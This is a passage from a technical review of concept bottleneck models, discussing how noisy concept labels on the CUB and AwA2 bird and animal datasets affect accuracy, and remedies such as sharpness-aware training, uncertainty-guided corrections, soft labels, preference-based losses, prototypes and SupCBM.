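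Their CUB experiments start from Koh and colleagues' class-level labels for 112 concepts. The corrupted labels differ between photographs of the same species, but the differences are unrelated to what the photographs show.

The main results are for independently trained CBMs, averaged over three runs:

| Labels reversed | CUB concept accuracy | CUB species accuracy | CUB species accuracy, every concept corrected | AwA2 class accuracy |
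|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Label errors may do less harm on AwA2 because it has about 750 photographs per class, compared with about 60 in CUB, so random errors average out better. Park and colleagues also corrupted the class labels, alone and together with the concept labels. Corrupting only the class labels did little harm, while corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much harm as corrupting both.

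In the fourth column, someone has corrected every concept, so any remaining error comes from the class predictor $f$ and not the concept predictor $g$. At 20% noise, $f$ still identifies 95.7% of birds from correct concepts, so most of the damage must come from $g$'s scores. At 40% noise, $f$ itself has learned too little from the corrupted lists.

Independent training also loses accuracy because it fits $f$ on binary labels, whereas noise makes the scores that $f$ receives from $g$ less extreme. At 30% noise, sequential training, which fits $f$ on those scores, identified 47.0% of birds with the same kind of concept predictor, about twice the 23.3% in the table.

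Park and colleagues also tested mistaken corrections by setting a few concepts to wrong values. A CBM trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more.

The concept alignment score, used to measure interpretability, compares a model's internal representations with the concept labels. On CUB it fell from 84.3% without noise to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%. This shows that the representations of birds with and without a concept became harder to separate. The score doesn't measure grounding, because a model could match the class-level reference labels through class lookup.

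### A few concepts account for most of the loss

Park and colleagues reversed labels at the same rate for every concept, but accuracy fell far more on some concepts than on others. They call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average over all 112 concepts. About 23% of concepts met this definition. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest.

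For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the species prediction were all susceptible. This helps explain why an 11-point fall in concept accuracy can eliminate nearly all the species accuracy. When Park and colleagues corrected the most susceptible concepts first, a single correction raised species accuracy by around 10 points at noise levels such as 20% and 30%. Fewer than five corrections often raised it to the level of a model trained on clean labels.

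They suspect that susceptible concepts have more ambiguous meanings, and that noise drowns out the signal for rare ones. A simpler explanation also fits the figures. An accuracy of 39.6% is worse than a coin toss, and random errors alone would not produce it unless the model favoured one answer. About a fifth of class-level labels are "present". If noise makes the model answer "absent" too often, the model will miss many attributes that a species has but make almost no errors on those the species lacks. The susceptible concepts of a species would then mostly be the ones it has, which are also useful for identifying it. Reporting errors on present and absent concepts separately would test this.

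### Joint training hides the damage

Jointly trained CBMs kept much more of their species accuracy under noise, but lost more concept accuracy:

| Labels reversed | Independent: concepts | Independent: species | Joint: concepts | Joint: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

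At 40% noise, the joint model identified the species of half the birds, although its concept accuracy was well below the 80% or so it would have got by always answering "absent". Its soft concept scores evidently still contained a lot of information about the species. That information probably came from the class error, which reaches the concept units only under joint training. Someone who looked only at species accuracy would badly underestimate the harm from the noise.

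The joint model's concept accuracy also stayed within about four points of the share of labels left intact (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%). A network would score about this well if it memorised individual wrong labels and repeated them for similar photographs, in which case the random errors would not cancel out.

Real annotations may be harder to learn from than these artificial errors. The jointly trained CBM of Saralajew and colleagues identified 58% of birds after training on the annotators' labels, which differ from the class-level ones about as often as Park and colleagues' labels do at 20% noise. This comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differ. But annotators' labels also contain true observations of atypical birds, and confusions that are more common for some species than others.

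Park and colleagues tried several less uniform kinds of noise. When errors stayed within a group such as wing colour, accuracy fell about as much as it did with uniform noise. When the researchers corrupted concept labels only in photographs whose species label they had also changed, uncertain concepts still tended to be the susceptible ones. Neither kind of noise gave all photographs of a species the same error.

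One of their supplementary experiments had ChatGPT fill in the CUB attributes once for each species, so any mistake applied to the whole species. These labels agreed with the original class-level labels only 21.8% of the time. This figure probably measures the overlap between attributes marked as present. It cannot be the share of matching labels among all 112 concepts, since marking every concept absent would match about 80%. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, only 5.8 points fewer than with the original labels, whereas reversing a random 10% of labels had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

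This contrast would be expected if consistency matters more than correctness. A list of wrong attributes can still identify a species if the list is distinctive and every photograph of the species is labelled with it. High species accuracy therefore does not show that a new source of labels is accurate.

### Sharpness-aware training and correcting uncertain concepts

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose has one stage for training and one for use. During training, they apply sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method that looks for weights at which small changes do not increase the loss much. For weights $w$ and a radius $\rho$, it solves

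$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell(w + \varepsilon)$$

At each step, the method moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Park and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear model, this update penalises large activations and large weights, which limits how strongly a few wrong labels can affect the network.

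On CUB, SAM raised species accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% without added noise, from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for wrong labels specifically, since it helped most when there was no added noise. Overall concept accuracy rose by less than one point in each case, but accuracy on the susceptible concepts rose by about 4 points at both noise levels. The concept alignment score rose by 2 to 3 points.

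When the model is in use, a person corrects its most uncertain concepts first. Park and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probability $\hat{c}$,

$$H(\hat{c}) = -\hat{c}\log\hat{c} - (1-\hat{c})\log(1-\hat{c})$$

which is highest at 0.5. Nobody can tell which concepts are susceptible without a model trained on clean labels, and uncertainty serves as a substitute. The two were positively correlated among the susceptible concepts, but not among the others.

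With ordinary training at 20% noise, ten corrections in random order raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Ten corrections of the most uncertain concepts instead raised it to 82.0%, or to 85.1% when combined with SAM. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 12.4%. As in other simulations on CUB, part of the gain comes from hints about the true species.

This ranking works for random errors because they make scores less extreme. With a random error rate of 20%, the ideal score for a black-winged bird is 0.8, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If all the labels of a species are wrong, the model may give the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, which has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A person who starts with the most uncertain concepts would reach that error last. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-calibrated uncertainty.

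Neither stage of the remedy has been shown to remove class lookup, and these experiments could not have shown it. The clean labels are the same for a whole species. The best way to recover them from noisy copies is therefore to recognise the species and average over its photographs, so higher concept accuracy could mean better class lookup. The playing-card images of Furby and colleagues would make a better test, because each card label is correct and the cards vary within a class. One could corrupt some of those labels, train with and without SAM, and check whether each unit still responds to the right card.

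### Using the annotators' certainty

CUB's certainty ratings can be used to reduce noise without averaging over a species, for example by giving uncertain labels less weight in training. Saralajew and colleagues did this for their instance-level models, with a weight of 1 for "definitely" and 0.4 for a guess. Suppose ten photographs look alike, six workers are sure that the wing is black, and four guess that it is not. The best score for these photographs is 0.6 without weights and $6/(6 + 4 \times 0.4)$, or 0.79, with them.

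They did not test the weights separately, so it is unknown how much the weights contributed to the better localisation with instance-level labels. The contribution may be small, because labels rated "definitely" agree with the class-level labels only slightly more often than other labels do.

The other option is to replace 0 and 1 with a probability, called a soft label. If a bird's legs are hidden, a very low weight means the photograph contributes almost nothing to training the leg-colour unit, which can still predict the colour from the species. A soft label of 0.5 instead trains the unit to give a middling score when the legs are out of view. Class lookup cannot fit this, because the label depends on whether the legs are visible. However, the confidence labels that Bader and colleagues tried gave instance-level training no advantage on their synthetic birds.

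Collins and colleagues examined how to turn the ratings into probabilities. It is unclear what probability a worker meant by "probably", and CEMs responded very differently to corrections depending on the number chosen. Each rating also covers a whole attribute group, so it is unclear which options the worker had in mind. Spreading the uncertainty over every option in the group made corrections much less useful than limiting it to the plausible ones.

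They also compared soft labels for each photograph with soft labels averaged over the species. Training on the averages made models better at handling uncertain corrections, including corrections based on a single worker's uncertain answers. The averages preserve the size of the majority, which voting discards. But every photograph of a species still gets the same number for a given concept, so training still rewards a model for identifying the species and looking up its number, whether that number is 0.6 or 1.

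To get better probabilities, Collins and colleagues collected a new set of labels, CUB-S. They recruited 89 people online to describe two photographs each. For each of the 28 attribute groups, participants selected the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. About half the photographs were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had repeatedly misidentified.

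More detailed answers were not necessarily more accurate. Participants tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones, and they rarely chose "buff", even for buff birds. Collins and colleagues compared the answers with the original CUB annotations averaged over each species. They stress that these averages are not a definitive truth. If a bird is atypical of its species, this comparison can make a correct answer look like an error.

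When the researchers used CUB-S to correct CEMs, some answers helped, but others turned correct species predictions into wrong ones. Training on soft labels reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. These results all concern species accuracy after corrections. They show that a model can learn to handle uncertain answers from a user, which is useful, but they don't show that its "tail" score depends more on the tail.

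### Training on preferences

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* leaves the labels as they are and changes the loss. It adapts a method that developers use to train language models on people's preferences between two answers. For each image $x$, the concept predictor draws a random set of concept values $c'$ from its own predicted probabilities $\pi$. Training then favours the labels $c$ over this sample by minimising

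$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(c' \mid x)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The method assumes only that the labels are better than the model's sample, not that they are correct. If the sample equals the labels, the model learns nothing from that image.

For a single concept, let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the label. Cross-entropy pushes the score towards the label with a strength of $1-p$. The preference loss pushes only when the sample differs from the label, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its average strength is $(1-p)^2$. On average, it therefore pushes a tenth as hard as cross-entropy when $p=0.9$, but still 90% as hard when $p=0.1$, where the label may well be wrong.

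To see what this does to random errors, take a black-winged bird whose label is wrong with probability $e$. The forces from right and wrong labels balance when

$$(1-e)(1-p)^2 = e\,p^2, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{e/(1-e)}}$$

where $p$ is now the score for "black wing". With 20% errors, the score settles at 0.67, compared with 0.8 under cross-entropy. The model is more cautious but still right after rounding. If the error affects the whole species, $e$ is 1 and the score goes to 0, so the preference loss learns such errors just as cross-entropy does.

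The paper proves that the noisy gradient is closer to the noise-free gradient with its preference loss than with cross-entropy. But the preference loss shrinks all the gradients, which could bring the two closer in absolute terms without reducing the influence of wrong labels relative to right ones. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

They too start from Koh and colleagues' class-level labels. In one of them, the researchers altered labels within attribute groups, for example from red wings to brown, and trained joint CBMs:

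| Groups altered | Cross-entropy: species | Cross-entropy: concept AUC | Preference loss: species | Preference loss: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 85.1% | 79.3% | 89.3% |
| 30% | 68.1% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 40% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The preference loss improved both measures at every noise level. The comparison may not be quite fair, because during training the researchers gave the labels of a random quarter of the concepts to the models trained with this loss and to the CEMs. They do not report doing this for the ordinary CBM.

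The preference loss made species accuracy robust to noise but did not keep the concepts intact. Between no noise and 40% noise, species accuracy fell by only 2 points, while concept AUC fell by 26. AUC does not depend on the threshold used to round the scores, so rounding cannot explain the gap. As in Park and colleagues' joint models, the scores remained almost as useful for identifying the species even though they predicted the attributes much less well.

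In another experiment, the researchers added more noise where annotators had been less certain, from 10% of labels at the highest certainty rating to 40% at the lowest. The amount of noise therefore depends on real uncertainty, but the errors are still artificial. With this noise, the preference loss raised a CBM's species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and its AUC from 87.6% to 91.3%.

A test with blocked images comes closest to measuring grounding. It covered random regions of CUB photographs and checked whether the model became less certain of concepts it had predicted correctly. The two losses differed only modestly overall, but the extra uncertainty was concentrated in a few concepts with cross-entropy and spread more evenly with the preference loss. However, the covered regions were chosen without regard to the concepts. A unit that uses the head to predict tail colour should also become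 less certain when the head is covered, so this result does not show that the right parts matter more.

### Labels from vision-language models and comparisons within a species

A vision-language model can label each photograph separately at little cost, without the fatigue and carelessness of crowd workers. But it may reintroduce errors shared across a class, because such models sometimes assigned Bader and colleagues' synthetic birds the species' usual attribute when the picture showed a different one. With this bias, each image still gets its own labels, but they are least reliable for atypical birds, which are the ones that show whether a network detects an attribute or infers it from the class.

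One could use CUB's part positions to ignore a class-level label whenever its body part is out of view. The model would then no longer be trained to predict a leg colour when the legs are hidden. But the remaining labels would still be identical within a species, so class lookup would still fit all of them.

Training can instead compare images of the same class. To learn "wheel" and not "car", for example, one would compare cars whose wheels are visible with cars whose wheels are not. For two photographs of the same species, $x^+$ with the label "black wing" and $x^-$ without it, a suitable loss on the concept score $s$ is

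$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x^+) - s(x^-)\big)$$

A unit that gives every bird of the species the same score has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, on every such pair. It can reduce this loss only by responding to something that differs between the two photographs. Class-level labels provide no such pairs, so this approach requires instance-level labels.

Comparing birds within a species is also very sensitive to noise in the instance-level labels. Suppose 60% of a species' birds have black wings, annotators are wrong 20% of the time, and we pair a bird labelled as having black wings with one labelled as not having them. The labels are right about both birds in 62% of such pairs and wrong about both in 4%, and in the remaining 34% the wings do not differ. If 95% of the birds have black wings, the labels are right about both birds in only 17% of pairs, and in 82% the wings do not differ. Comparisons within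 a species should therefore work best for attributes that really vary within it, and for labels that someone has checked. A network trained on these comparisons can still learn a shortcut if another visible feature, such as a streaked breast, varies together with the wing.

### Prototypes that a user can inspect

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) lets users find and fix labelling errors in the trained model. A segmentation network first cuts an image into parts. The model then matches each part to the most similar prototype, a learned example image with its own list of concepts, and assigns those concepts to the part. A class predictor combines the concepts of all the parts.

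A table shows each prototype next to its concepts. If a prototype labelled "red" shows a blue wing, the user can change its label, delete it or add a better one, and the change affects every image that matches the prototype. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar real image part, so that users see a realistic picture. It also recomputes the prototype's internal representation from that picture, so that the representation can't hold information that the picture lacks.

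The model masks everything outside a part, so when the parts are small, a concept predicted from the wing region cannot depend on the head. On CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues use no segmenter and treat the whole image as one part, as Saralajew and colleagues note. Each prototype is then a picture of a whole bird with a list of concepts.

With class-level labels, such a model could learn one or more prototypes per species, each with the species' stored list. That would be class lookup in a form the user can read. The user could spot some errors, such as a leg colour listed next to a picture without legs. But a picture of a typical Blue Jay next to a correct list for Blue Jays would look fine, and the user could not tell whether the match depended on the crown or on the rest of the bird. To check, the user would have to hide or change the crown.

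### Tying concepts to classes on purpose

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach to instance-level labelling. It builds the link between concepts and classes into its model, SupCBM, to stop the class predictor from using hidden information.

GPT-4 first lists the most important visible parts of each class and then describes their shape, colour or size. A fixed matrix $I$ records which concepts belong to each class, with $I_{ij} = 1$ if concept $i$ belongs to class $j$. Each training image can receive only concepts listed for its class. For each part, the image-text model CLIP selects the descriptions that best fit the image, so images of the same class can have different labels.

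SupCBM has no trained class predictor. The score for class $j$ is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts,

$$l_j = \sum_i \hat{c}_i\, I_{ij}$$

and training minimises a weighted sum of the concept error and the class error. Unlike an ordinary class predictor, SupCBM cannot use small differences in the soft score of a shared concept to tell two classes apart, because the concept adds the same amount to both. Only concepts that belong to one class and not the other can separate the two. Sun and colleagues report that this greatly reduces leakage and that SupCBM is more accurate than earlier CBMs.

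The design blocks one route for class information but makes another easier to use, because the class error still trains the concept units. With the fixed matrix, the easiest way to reduce that error is to raise the scores of all concepts listed for the correct class. Through this class lookup, the unit for "long tail" can raise its score when it recognises a cat from its face, whether or not the tail is in the picture.

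SupCBM cannot learn from exceptions. If the list for Blue Jays contains "blue crown" and no other crown colour, no training photograph of a Blue Jay can have the label "yellow crown", even if it clearly shows one. That may be acceptable for explaining which typical features distinguish two classes, but for describing the bird in a particular photograph, it introduces the error that instance-level labels are supposed to prevent.
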